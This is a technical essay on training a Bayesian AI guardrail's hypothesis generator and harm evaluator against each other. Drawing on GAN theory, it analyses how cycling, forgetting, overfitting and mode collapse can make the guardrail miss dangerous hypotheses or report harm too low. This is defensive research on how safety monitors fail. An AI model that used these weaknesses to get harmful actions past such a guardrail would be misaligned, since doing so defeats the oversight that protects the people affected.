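# Instability when a hypothesis generator and a harm evaluator are trained against each other

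## The guardrail, its two models and the four ways their training can fail

In AI safety, a guardrail is a program that checks what another AI system is about to do and blocks the action if it looks too dangerous. Most guardrails in use today are classifiers, models that read a prompt or an answer and score it. A Bayesian guardrail instead considers many hypotheses about how the world works, weighs each one by how well it fits the evidence, and estimates how likely the action would be to cause harm if that hypothesis were true. It allows the action only if no reasonably plausible hypothesis makes the action look dangerous.

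There are far too many possible hypotheses to check one by one. A practical guardrail would therefore need a neural network that proposes the hypotheses worth checking (the hypothesis generator) and probably a second network that scores how probable harm is under each of them (the harm evaluator). Engineers could train each network on the other's output, which is called co-training. Machine-learning researchers have trained similar pairs for more than a decade, most notably in generative adversarial networks (GANs), with mixed results. The two networks can keep adjusting to each other in cycles without settling, lose skills they once had, or produce only a narrow range of outputs. A guardrail with the same faults could let a dangerous action through while every metric the engineers monitored looked normal.

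### The 2024 guardrail and its bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, gave this kind of guardrail its mathematical form. Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the pioneers of deep learning. In the paper, a hypothesis τ (the paper's word is "theory") is a probability distribution over observations. One hypothesis, τ*, is true and produced the data, but nobody knows which one it is. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability P(τ). After the data D arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by the probability that τ assigned to the data, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

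P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

The result is the posterior, or plausibility, of the hypothesis. Each hypothesis τ also yields a probability of harm, P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), where H is the yes-or-no event that harm occurs and x is the situation and the action under consideration. The developer does not have to write down a safety rule, but someone has to build a process that produces information about harm, which the paper leaves to future work.

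Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, and nobody knows who. Averaging their harm estimates amounts to a vote, which goes wrong if the right member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but real committee members are not equally wise, and the least sensible of them could then decide everything. The guardrail therefore multiplies each harm estimate by the plausibility of the hypothesis behind it and picks the hypothesis with the largest product:

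τ̃ = the τ that maximizes P(τ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

This is the "cautious but plausible" hypothesis, τ̃. The guardrail then takes the harm probability under τ̃, without the plausibility factor, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

The paper's Proposition 3.3, the harm probability bound, states that after some number N of observations the true harm probability never exceeds the reported one:

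P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D)

The proof starts from the fact that, once enough data have come in, τ* has a higher posterior than any rival. Multiplying τ̃'s harm probability by τ*'s posterior therefore gives at least as much as multiplying it by τ̃'s own posterior. That second product is at least as large as τ*'s harm probability times τ*'s posterior, because τ̃ has the largest such product of all hypotheses. Dividing by τ*'s posterior shows that τ̃'s harm probability is at least as high as τ*'s. The proof relies on the search to find the hypothesis with the largest product. It still holds if an imperfect search returns a hypothesis whose product is at least as large as τ*'s, but fails if the product is smaller.

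The proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution (i.i.d.), that the hypotheses form a countable set of distinct distributions, and that the true one has a nonzero prior. It proves that N exists but gives no way to tell whether the data have reached it.

Even perfect Bayesian reasoning can fail to settle when the true hypothesis is not among those considered. The paper gives an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin in front of a reasoner who assumes it is biased, either towards heads or equally towards tails. The reasoner's belief swings between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other infinitely often. So if a guardrail's output never settles, the cause may be a missing hypothesis rather than a fault in its training.

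The data an agent collects are not i.i.d., because its actions change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove a different bound for that case. The bound is the highest harm probability among the top hypotheses when ranked by posterior, where a hypothesis is included if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at least the true harm probability at every time step.

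### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a folder on a hospital's server, and harm means losing records that staff still need. This example uses three hypotheses with invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Harm probability if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder holds old logs | 0.905 | 0.01 | 0.00905 |
| A live system still uses some of the files | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
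| The folder is a link to the patient database | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |

The live-files hypothesis has the largest product, so the guardrail reports a harm probability of 0.5. Averaging over the three hypotheses would have given about 0.059. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would block the deletion, while one that used the average would allow it.

If the evaluator drifts and scores the live-files hypothesis at 0.05, the product for that hypothesis falls to 0.0045. The old-logs hypothesis then has the largest product, and the reported bound drops from 0.5 to 0.01. The same drop occurs if the generator stops proposing the live-files hypothesis, even though every harm score is still correct. The opposite mistake is to ignore plausibility and look only for the highest harm probability. The guardrail then selects the database hypothesis and reports 0.9. It will block nearly everything, because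 almost any action is harmful under some imaginable hypothesis.

Proposition 3.3 guarantees less here than it may seem to. If the data have already reached N, the most plausible hypothesis is true, the folder holds old logs, and the figure of 0.5 was needlessly cautious. Losing the live-files hypothesis would then be harmless, but the loss does damage if the data fall short of N and that hypothesis is true despite its 9 percent. Nobody can tell from the numbers which case holds. Much of the guardrail's practical value therefore comes from continuing to consider the next most plausible hypotheses, which a badly trained pair is likely to lose.

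Under the bound for non-i.i.d. data, requiring more certainty can raise the value the guardrail reports. If each of the three hypotheses has a prior of one third, a guarantee that holds with 90 percent probability allows α to be just below 0.033. The guardrail then keeps the old-logs and live-files hypotheses and reports 0.5. For 99 percent, α must be below 0.0033, so the guardrail also keeps the database hypothesis and reports 0.9.

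### Why the search would go to a trained generator

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a toy problem, the "exploding bandit". An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a set level. There are only 1,024 possible strings, so a program can score every hypothesis exactly, and the experiment involved no learned search. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was very conservative, and both explosions and rewards were rare. Bengio and colleagues note that the game does not meet that proposition's conditions, so the result suggests that such a guardrail can be too cautious but does not test the bound.

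Outside toy problems, nobody can list all the hypotheses. Each new action also has its own most worrying hypothesis, so the search must be repeated for every action the agent considers. The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems and suggests amortized inference as a plausible answer, where the main computation is done once, to train a neural network that can then produce good candidates quickly. Six months earlier, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio had asked for learned heuristics good enough that failing to find a plausible and harmful hypothesis "inspires confidence that none exist". That is a lot to ask of a neural network, because its failure to find such a hypothesis would then count as evidence that the action is safe.

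For such work, Bengio and his co-authors most often name the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object piece by piece, such as a hypothesis one statement at a time, and a given reward function scores the finished object. Training adjusts the network until it produces each object with probability proportional to its reward, and the match is exact if the training loss reaches zero. Training requires only a way to score candidates, not a collection of good examples. With the product from the table as its reward, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would propose the live-files hypothesis in about 77 percent of draws, old logs in 15 percent and the database in 8 percent. Engineers can concentrate the draws on high-reward hypotheses by raising the rewards to a power, which researchers call lowering the temperature. Squaring them raises the live-files share to about 95 percent. A GFlowNet's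 objective penalizes settling on a single high-scoring hypothesis, whereas an ordinary reward-maximizing generator could do so and still count as fully trained.

But the objective does not guarantee that the network finds every plausible hypothesis. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The network learns the reward only at the points it visits, so a highly plausible hypothesis that it never samples produces no error for training to correct. The paper adds that researchers have so far used these methods only for narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's largest models.

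### The co-training loop

GANs supply the other half of the picture. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014, and their best-known use is making images. A generator turns random noise z into images G(z). A discriminator D looks at a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator's updates raise its scores for real images and lower them for generated ones, while the generator's updates change its images so that the discriminator scores them higher. In the original form both act on one quantity, which the discriminator pushes up and the generator pushes down:

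E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is an average. At the ideal equilibrium, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. In practice, training updates the two networks in small steps, each against a version of the other that has just changed, and this does not guarantee that they reach the equilibrium.

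The case for training a guardrail this way starts from the concern, raised at the end of the 2024 paper, that a neural risk estimator is open to adversarial attack. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio repeats the concern for a general audience, saying that the agent that proposes the actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimator. The usual answer in machine learning is to find the loopholes first and train on them. Bengio and colleagues move in this direction in the 2025 paper. They suggest that a guardrail could generate explanations and synthetic cases to close a loophole immediately, and they plan to reuse GFlowNet methods developed for automated red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. Having a generator attack the evaluator throughout training would be a modest step further.

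The loop below takes that step. It is a hypothetical combination of the 2024 paper's search and GAN-style training, and the paper does not propose it.

1. Draw a situation and a candidate action from a store of cases.
2. The generator proposes a batch of hypotheses about that case.
3. A separate calculation gives each hypothesis its plausibility, from its prior and its fit to a fixed set of data.
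4. The evaluator scores how probable harm is if each hypothesis is true.
5. A judge, meaning some source of labels outside both models, supplies reference values for those harm probabilities.
6. An update moves the evaluator's scores on this batch towards the judge's values.
7. Another update makes the generator more likely to produce hypotheses that earned a high reward. The reward can be plausibility times the evaluator's harm score, which trains the generator to search. Or it can be plausibility times the gap between the evaluator's score and the judge's, which trains it to attack.
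8. Go back to the start with both models changed.

The generator determines which hypotheses the evaluator trains on, and the evaluator's scores enter the generator's reward. The loop shares these two dependences with a GAN. If engineers remove either dependence, by freezing the evaluator or training it on a fixed set of hypotheses, one model has a stationary target again.

The search reward in step 7 still sets the generator against the evaluator. The generator drifts towards plausible hypotheses whose harm the evaluator overrates, because overrated harm raises the reward as much as real harm does. It also drifts away from hypotheses whose harm the evaluator underrates, so the evaluator rarely gets the examples that would correct this error.

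### False alarms, misses and the judge

An attack is a generator output that causes the evaluator, or the guardrail that relies on it, to make a mistake. The mistake can be a false alarm or a miss. In a false alarm, an implausible hypothesis is treated as a serious danger and the guardrail blocks a harmless action. In a miss, a dangerous hypothesis gets a low harm score and the guardrail may let a harmful action through.

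The two models' outputs are not enough to determine whether an attack has succeeded, because they can be the same whether it has or not. Suppose the generator proposes that the hospital folder holds last night's laboratory results, and the evaluator puts the probability of harm at 0.02. If the correct probability under that hypothesis is 0.6, the generator has found an error by the evaluator, so the generator should be rewarded and the evaluator corrected. If the laboratory keeps its own copies and the correct probability is 0.02, the generator should get no reward.

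Catching false alarms requires a different kind of judge, one that checks hypotheses against the evidence. Suppose the generator proposes that deleting the folder triggers a hidden program that switches off the ventilators, and the evaluator gives this a harm score of 0.95. The score is right given the hypothesis, but the evidence doesn't support taking the hypothesis seriously. Step 3 of the loop makes this check. Bengio is fairly relaxed about such errors because one can sample hypotheses from the network, check them against data, and train the network to stop producing the bad ones. The check is only as good as the plausibility calculation, though. According to the 2025 paper, a neural network may have to estimate how well a hypothesis fits the data, and that network can also make mistakes.

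Labels for misses are harder to get because people want a guardrail to recognize catastrophes that have never happened. These labels could come from simulations, human reviewers, or a language model that reads a written safety specification. Bengio advises against having people label examples of harm because, he argues, a model would overfit them too easily. The 2024 paper allows for a language model to generate the specification, "perhaps unreliably".

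Even with honest records, an evaluator can learn the wrong meaning of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in whether H means that harm has occurred or that the recording system has registered harm. While the recorder works, no observation can distinguish the two, so their relative plausibility stays as the prior set it. If the recorder ever fails, the data favour the second hypothesis, which is the wrong one. Similarly, an evaluator that learns from a judge learns to predict the judge, so if the judge is faulty, the loop could converge smoothly on a wrong answer, and more stable training would not prevent this.

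### Four failures and what each does to the bound

Cycling means that both models keep changing and return to earlier states without settling. For example, the evaluator might learn to score live-system hypotheses correctly, so the generator moves on to hypotheses about links and permissions. The evaluator's scores for live-system hypotheses then become less accurate, and the generator returns to them. The reported bound for the same deletion request might swing between 0.5 and 0.01, so the finished guardrail's output would depend on when the engineers stopped training. The average loss can look flat throughout, because at any moment the evaluator is handling some attacks well and others badly.

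Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the evaluator once had. It can be part of a cycle, but it can also happen when the generator drops a kind of hypothesis and never returns to it. Forgetting is then especially hard to notice, because no new training example exposes it. The drift in the worked example, from a correct 0.5 to 0.05, is forgetting.

An evaluator that overfits to recent attacks learns little that carries over to attacks it has not seen. After training on a thousand attacks on hospital servers, it might give high scores to anything that mentions a hospital and low scores to the same danger in a payroll system. The bound is then accurate for the current generator's hypotheses but may be too high or too low for others. Engineers who test the evaluator only on the current generator's output will see good results.

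In collapse, the generator's output narrows to one or a few attack families, groups of attacks that exploit the same weakness. Even with a flawless evaluator, the bound still falls to 0.01 because the generator never proposes the live-files hypothesis for scoring. Bengio uses the term "missing mode" for a plausible hypothesis that the network fails to produce. He calls this the really serious danger, worse than a spurious hypothesis that only adds caution, and points out that sampling from the network does not reveal what is missing. He suggests drawing some samples from a more exploratory generator and making sure that the system at least considers the theories humans have already written down.

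Collapse can also push the bound up. If the generator keeps producing ventilator stories and the plausibility check fails to filter them out, the guardrail reports a bound near 0.9 for harmless actions. Users complain when a guardrail blocks their work, so this error gets noticed, whereas a bound that is too low draws no complaints until something goes wrong.

An evaluator that forgets or overfits puts a wrong harm probability into the product, and a collapsed generator leaves fewer hypotheses to take the maximum over. Either failure can leave the guardrail with a hypothesis whose true product is smaller than that of τ*, in which case the proof no longer supports the inequality. The failures can also cause each other. A collapsed generator trains the evaluator on a narrow range of examples, which can cause it to forget, and forgetting makes an old attack effective again.

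### Has anyone trained such a pair?

A search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no published training run in which a generator of world hypotheses and a harm evaluator learn from each other's output, but the search was too brief to rule one out.

The nearest match is ARBITER, a guardrail for language models described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). For each prompt, it writes a "safe hypothesis" arguing for the strongest plausible benign reading and an "unsafe hypothesis" arguing for the strongest plausible harmful one, then predicts a safety label. Its developers fine-tune it on hypotheses it generated itself, and report that this can work better than training on reasoning from larger teacher models. The resemblance is partly in the word "hypothesis", since ARBITER's hypotheses are readings of a prompt, while those of the 2024 guardrail are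 theories of how the world works. ARBITER also uses a single model to write both sides of the argument, so there is no opposing model whose changes could set off a cycle.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates a model that proposes statements from one that assigns probabilities to them, but it presents only a design and a safety argument. Evidence on how the loop would behave so has to come from systems that share only part of it, of which researchers have studied GANs the longest.

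## Cycling in the smallest adversarial game: the Dirac-GAN

A full-size GAN has millions of parameters, so when its training fails to converge, it is hard to say why. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to the Dirac-GAN, a game with two parameters, one for each network. A few lines of algebra show why this game cycles and which remedies stop the cycling.

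### The game and its circle

Every real data point in the Dirac-GAN is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number, θ, which training can change. The discriminator multiplies its input by a slope, ψ, so that D(x) = ψx. A high score here means "generated", the reverse of the convention in Goodfellow's original formula. The objective is

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

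The discriminator's updates raise L and the generator's updates lower it. The real point gets a score of 0 whatever the slope, so the second term is constant and only the product ψθ matters. With infinitely small steps, the two parameters change at these rates:

dθ/dt = −f′(ψθ) · ψ

dψ/dt = f′(ψθ) · θ

The derivative f′ is always positive and equals 0.5 at zero. Both rates are zero only at θ = ψ = 0, the game's only equilibrium, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator is flat.

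Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator's slope rises, because a positive slope gives the generated point a higher score than the real one. The positive slope then pushes θ down towards 0. When θ gets there, the generator is perfect, but the slope is at its steepest, so θ overshoots to the negative side. The slope now falls, passes through zero and pushes θ back up. The squared distance from the equilibrium never changes along the way:

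d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = 2θ · (−f′ψ) + 2ψ · (f′θ) = 0

The pair therefore moves around a circle forever, with a radius set by the starting point. The loss is a poor indicator of this cycling because L exactly equals its equilibrium value four times per turn, whenever θ or ψ passes through zero.

For the behaviour close to the equilibrium, one can replace f′(ψθ) with the constant f′(0). The equations then become linear, with the matrix

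[ 0, −f′(0) ; f′(0), 0 ]

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i, or ±0.5i here. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. The real part is zero, so the motion is pure rotation. One turn takes 2π/0.5, or about 12.6 units of time, which is about 126 steps of size 0.1.

Mescheder and colleagues say the game cycles because nothing flattens the discriminator when the generator is perfect. When θ = 0, the discriminator's slope stays the same whatever its value, and any nonzero slope pushes the generator away. They argue that the same thing can happen with images. Natural images probably occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and a discriminator can keep a slope that points off the surface. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training converges from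 starting points near equilibrium when the data fill the space smoothly, so not every GAN has to cycle.

### Simultaneous and alternating updates

Actual training takes steps of a finite size h. In simultaneous updates, both networks compute their steps from the same old values. Each step then follows a tangent to the circle and lands outside it. By Pythagoras, the step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h²f′(ψθ)². With f′(0) = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the distance in the linearized game grows by a factor of √1.0025, or about 1.00125, per step, and by about 3.5 over 1,000 steps. With half the step size and twice as many steps, it still grows by a factor of about 1.9. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance grows for every step size and every starting point other than the equilibrium.

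In alternating updates, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds to the new θ. The eigenvalues of a full round of updates then have absolute value 1 if h · f′(0) · √(n_g · n_d) is at most 2, where n_g and n_d are the numbers of generator and discriminator updates per round. With one update each and h = 0.1, the linearized pair stays on the ellipse θ² + ψ² − 0.05θψ = constant, and its distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 2.5 percent. In simulations of the full game, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles and no sign of convergence. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) describes alternation in such games as a symplectic integrator, a kind of method astronomers use to keep simulated planets in their orbits. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) reports the same contrast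 between divergence and a limit cycle for a wider class of games.

Even when the two parameters never settle, their average over time can approach the equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves this for alternating updates in a closely related game whose objective is the product of the two parameters. The average of all iterates approaches the equilibrium at a distance proportional to one over the number of steps, whereas with simultaneous updates the average diverges. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, prove a similar rate for games in which each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, provided that some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. These results are less helpful for training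 neural networks, because a network with averaged weights need not compute the average of the original networks' outputs. Engineers would normally deploy the last saved version of each model, which is still a point on the cycle.

The order of updates also matters in larger networks. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) reports training GANs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using plain gradient descent and many combinations of learning rates. Simultaneous updates did substantially worse than alternating ones. Rosca's analysis treats a finite simultaneous step as an exact motion under slightly altered objectives, in which each network also increases the size of the other's gradient. Adding terms that cancel this effect made the Dirac-GAN converge. With these terms, simultaneous training on CIFAR-10 also matched Rosca's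 best score with Adam, a standard optimizer, though it took longer and results varied more between runs.

### Penalizing the slope

Alternation keeps the cycle from growing, but something has to pull the pair inwards if it is to converge. A zero-centred gradient penalty does this by charging the discriminator for having a slope at all. In the Dirac-GAN it subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, where γ sets the strength. The discriminator's rate of change becomes f′(ψθ)θ − γψ, and the linear system has the matrix

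[ 0, −f′(0) ; f′(0), −γ ]

Its eigenvalues solve λ² + γλ + f′(0)² = 0, which gives

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

Every positive γ makes the real parts negative. Both kinds of update then converge from nearby starting points if the steps are small enough.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals inwards, losing about 72 percent of the distance per turn |
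| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Moves in without oscillating |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | Does not oscillate, but converges about ten times more slowly than with γ = 1 |

The critical strength is 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 here. A much stronger penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that it barely moves the generator.

For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues define two versions of the penalty: R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope at real data points, and R2 penalizes it at generated ones. They prove that either is enough for local convergence if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the discriminator can detect any small deviation, and some technical conditions hold. On simple two-dimensional problems, the penalties did only slightly better than unregularized training. On harder image sets, including all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, unregularized training quickly collapsed,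 while training with R1 was stable.

### Other regularizers in the same game

Instance noise, which adds Gaussian noise to both real and generated points, also makes the Dirac-GAN converge. With this f, a noise variance of 2 is just enough to remove the rotation. Consensus optimization, which penalizes the gradients of both networks, converges too, but Mescheder and colleagues warn that in deep networks it can create new points where training settles that are not solutions of the original game.

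The non-saturating loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 to give the generator a stronger signal early in training, is a borderline case. With infinitely small steps, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks very slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of time. But with simultaneous steps of any fixed size, training is still unstable near the equilibrium.

Several well-known training methods fail to converge on the Dirac-GAN. A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) limits how steep the discriminator can be. The best slope jumps from one limit to the other whenever θ changes sign, and a fixed number of discriminator updates cannot keep up with the jump. WGAN-GP replaces the limit with a penalty that pulls the slope towards a nonzero target, so the discriminator keeps moving the generator even when it already matches the data. DRAGAN fails for similar reasons. Giving the two networks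 different learning rates did not make the unregularized game converge either.

These failures should not count too heavily against the methods, because a method can fail to reach the equilibrium of this game and still be useful, at least when people judge the results by looking at pictures. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has produced good image generators, and they suggest that Wasserstein methods might converge if training kept the discriminator exactly optimal.

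### The relativistic GAN of 2025

More recent work has kept the diagnosis and the repair. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, use a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator compares a generated image with a real one:

L(θ, ψ) = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))]

The purpose of the comparison is to prevent collapse. A conventional discriminator can separate all real images from all generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator can then succeed by moving its images just across it, wherever that is easiest. Comparing images in pairs keeps a boundary near each real image. In the Dirac-GAN, however, the real point always scores 0, so the relativistic loss is f(ψθ), the same as before except for a constant. The pair follows the same circle, and the gradient penalty repairs it in the same way. (The paper's formula for the repaired eigenvalues omits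 the square on f′(0), but its own matrix implies it.)

Huang and colleagues then tested the losses on StackedMNIST, a set of images that each combine three handwritten digits, which makes 1,000 possible combinations.

| Loss and penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, R1 only | Diverged early |
| Relativistic, R1 only | Diverged early |
| Conventional, R1 and R2 | Stable, 693 of 1,000 combinations |
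| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | Stable, all 1,000 combinations |

The theorem shows that R1 alone is enough near the equilibrium, but training does not start near it. R1 leaves the discriminator unconstrained on generated images, and in the failed runs the discriminator's gradient on those images exploded. For the relativistic loss, changing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. In the third row, the conventional GAN trained stably but still missed 307 combinations, a failure that a flat training curve would not have revealed.

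With a modernized network, the same loss gave a Fréchet Inception distance of 2.75 on a set of human faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. The distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Most of the gain came from the network design. In shorter comparison runs, the new loss improved the score from 12.46 to 11.65, and changes to the architecture then lowered it to 7.05. The loss mattered mainly because it made training stable enough for those changes. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested their model on higher-resolution ImageNet images or on large text-to-image tasks.

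### From the Dirac-GAN to a harm evaluator

The game applies to the guardrail if θ is a position on a line through the space of hypotheses. For the hospital folder, suppose that hypotheses about live files lie to the right of zero, hypotheses about links to other folders lie to the left, and deletion is harmless at zero. ψ is then the slope of the evaluator's harm score along the line, so a positive ψ gives live files high scores and links low ones. A generator trained to find harms that the evaluator misses drifts left, the evaluator's slope reverses, and the generator drifts back. Real attack families are separate clusters and can form longer loops, but the line is enough to show the mechanism.

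The translation is weakest at the labels. In a GAN, the label depends on where an input came from, so an output of exactly 0 counts as generated even though it is identical to the real data. In the guardrail loop, a judge labels each hypothesis by its content, and the label stays the same when the generator changes. This removes the cycle in a simple variant of the game. Let the correct harm score at θ be sθ for some fixed s, and let the evaluator reduce half its squared error at the generator's current position. Then

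dψ/dt = (s − ψ) · θ²

The error in the slope, s − ψ, can only shrink, wherever the generator goes.

The cycle can return if the evaluator is too simple to represent the correct score. Suppose the correct score is |θ|, so that positions on both sides of zero are dangerous, but the evaluator still has only one slope, ψ. As in the Dirac-GAN, the scores are raw numbers rather than probabilities. With the generator at 1, training brings ψ to 1. The evaluator is then correct at 1, but at −1 it gives a score of −1 instead of 1. A generator that maximizes the evaluator's error jumps to −1, training moves ψ to −1, and the generator jumps back. A large network could represent both dangers at once, but it might still forget one while learning the other. Such forgetting is another cause of non-convergence in full-size GANs.

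The game's target is also too simple. A perfect Dirac generator outputs the same number every time, and in a guardrail that would be complete collapse. A hypothesis generator needs a different spread of proposals for each action. Nobody knows the right spread in advance, so engineers could not check whether training had started close enough to it for a proof of local convergence to apply.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the evaluator handles unseen inputs well. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) argue in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that penalizing the discriminator's slope only at real and generated samples makes training converge but doesn't help the discriminator generalize. Two finite sets of samples almost never overlap, even when they come from the same distribution, so a powerful discriminator can memorize which points belong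 to which set. Taking labels from a judge would remove that source of contradictory labels, but an evaluator could still memorize the judge's answers. Thanh-Tung and colleagues instead penalize the slope along paths between generated and real points, which pushes the discriminator towards the ideal one. The ideal discriminator becomes flat as the generated data approach the real data.

A harm evaluator should never become flat in this way, because the guardrail depends on the differences between its scores. Adding the zero-centred penalty to the variant with a judge and a correct slope of s makes the evaluator settle, for a fixed θ, at

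ψ = s · θ² / (θ² + γ)

At θ = 1, a penalty of 0.2 leaves 83 percent of the correct slope, and a penalty of 1 leaves half. The penalty of 1, which removes all oscillation from the Dirac-GAN, would therefore make this evaluator output half the true harm score at that point. To stabilize a harm evaluator without this bias, engineers would need something that pulls its scores towards the correct values instead of towards zero, such as older hypotheses that a judge has already labelled.

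## Forgetting in image GANs and what replaying old samples repairs

The real photographs in a GAN's training set stay fixed, but the generated images change with every update of the generator, so the discriminator faces a slightly different classification problem at each step. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, treat these problems as a sequence of tasks, where the task at step t is to separate the real images from the ones the generator produces at that step. The tasks become the same if the generator converges, but while it keeps changing, the task at step 5,000 may have little in common with the task at step 1,000.

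Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran name two causes of it in GANs. First, standard training computes each update from current samples only, so nothing in the update preserves the discriminator's outputs on earlier ones. Second, the features that separate current fakes from real data may not separate earlier fakes from real data, so learning the new task can overwrite the old solution. The generator makes this worse because its updates change the images in whatever direction increases the discriminator's errors.

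### Evidence that discriminators forget

In the simplest experiment, the real data were eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator's points bunched together in one place. The discriminator then rated points as more real the further they were from the bunch, whether or not any real data lay there. The generated points therefore all moved in roughly the same direction, and the bunch travelled around the circle without end. The discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified fakes from iteration 3,000 as real, so nothing kept the generator from returning to places it had left.

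On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Thanh-Tung and Tran took real images x and plotted the discriminator's scores for x + ku, where u is a random direction and k runs from −100 to 100. A good discriminator's scores should peak at k = 0, because moving either way adds noise. But at iteration 100,000, the scores near every real image they plotted kept falling as k increased, and at iteration 200,000 they kept rising. They saw this in all ten runs. Convolutional networks, which suit images better, did well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. On the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs, the scores again sloped in one direction and training did not converge.

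A reversed slope is only indirect evidence of forgetting. For a more direct test, Thanh-Tung and Tran saved some generated images and scored them repeatedly between iterations 10,000 and 200,000. In the plain GAN, the scores for the same image fluctuated, apparently at random. With a strong gradient penalty, they stayed below 0.5, correctly classifying the images as fake. The penalized discriminator was not trained on old images either, so replay is not the only way to stop this kind of forgetting.

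Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, ran a more controlled test. At regular intervals while training an MNIST GAN, they drew 70,000 images from the generator to make a series of "fake MNIST" datasets. They then trained a fresh discriminator on these datasets in sequence and retested it on the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the previous fakes fell steeply after each switch. The test is harsher than ordinary GAN training because the discriminator trained to convergence on each dataset before starting the next.

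Forgetting and collapse make each other worse. When all the fakes sit in one small region, the discriminator can separate them from the real data without learning what most real data look like, and its scores then don't push the generator to spread out. Collapse can also occur without forgetting. With a weaker gradient penalty, Thanh-Tung and Tran found a discriminator whose scores peaked at the real images, as they should, but the generator was still mildly collapsed. The peaks were so narrow that most fakes fell between them, where the scores were flat and gave the generator no gradient to follow.

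### Mixing old samples into new batches

A replay buffer stores earlier generator outputs, which engineers mix into the discriminator's later training. The Dirac-GAN shows why this can stop a cycle. Thanh-Tung and Tran gave its discriminator a hidden layer so that it could represent a peak at the real point, 0. When it trained on only the current fake, it did not learn the peak, and the generator and discriminator oscillated as before. They prove that the best response to a single fake is a score that only rises or only falls along the line, so any fake on the far side of 0 scores higher than the real point. They then added one old fake from the other side to the training data, and by iteration 10 the discriminator had its peak at 0. Only a small fluctuation remained, which they attribute to the learning rate. The extra point is the only change they describe, so this is fairly good evidence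 that the lack of old samples causes the cycling.

Replay works only if the model can hold the old and new answers at once. In the Dirac-GAN variant with a single slope, ψ, and a correct harm score of 1 at both 1 and −1, the slope kept jumping between those two values. With both positions in the buffer, training minimizes

(ψ − 1)² + (−ψ − 1)²

and the minimum is at ψ = 0. The cycle stops, but the evaluator now gives a harm score of 0 in both places where it should give 1.

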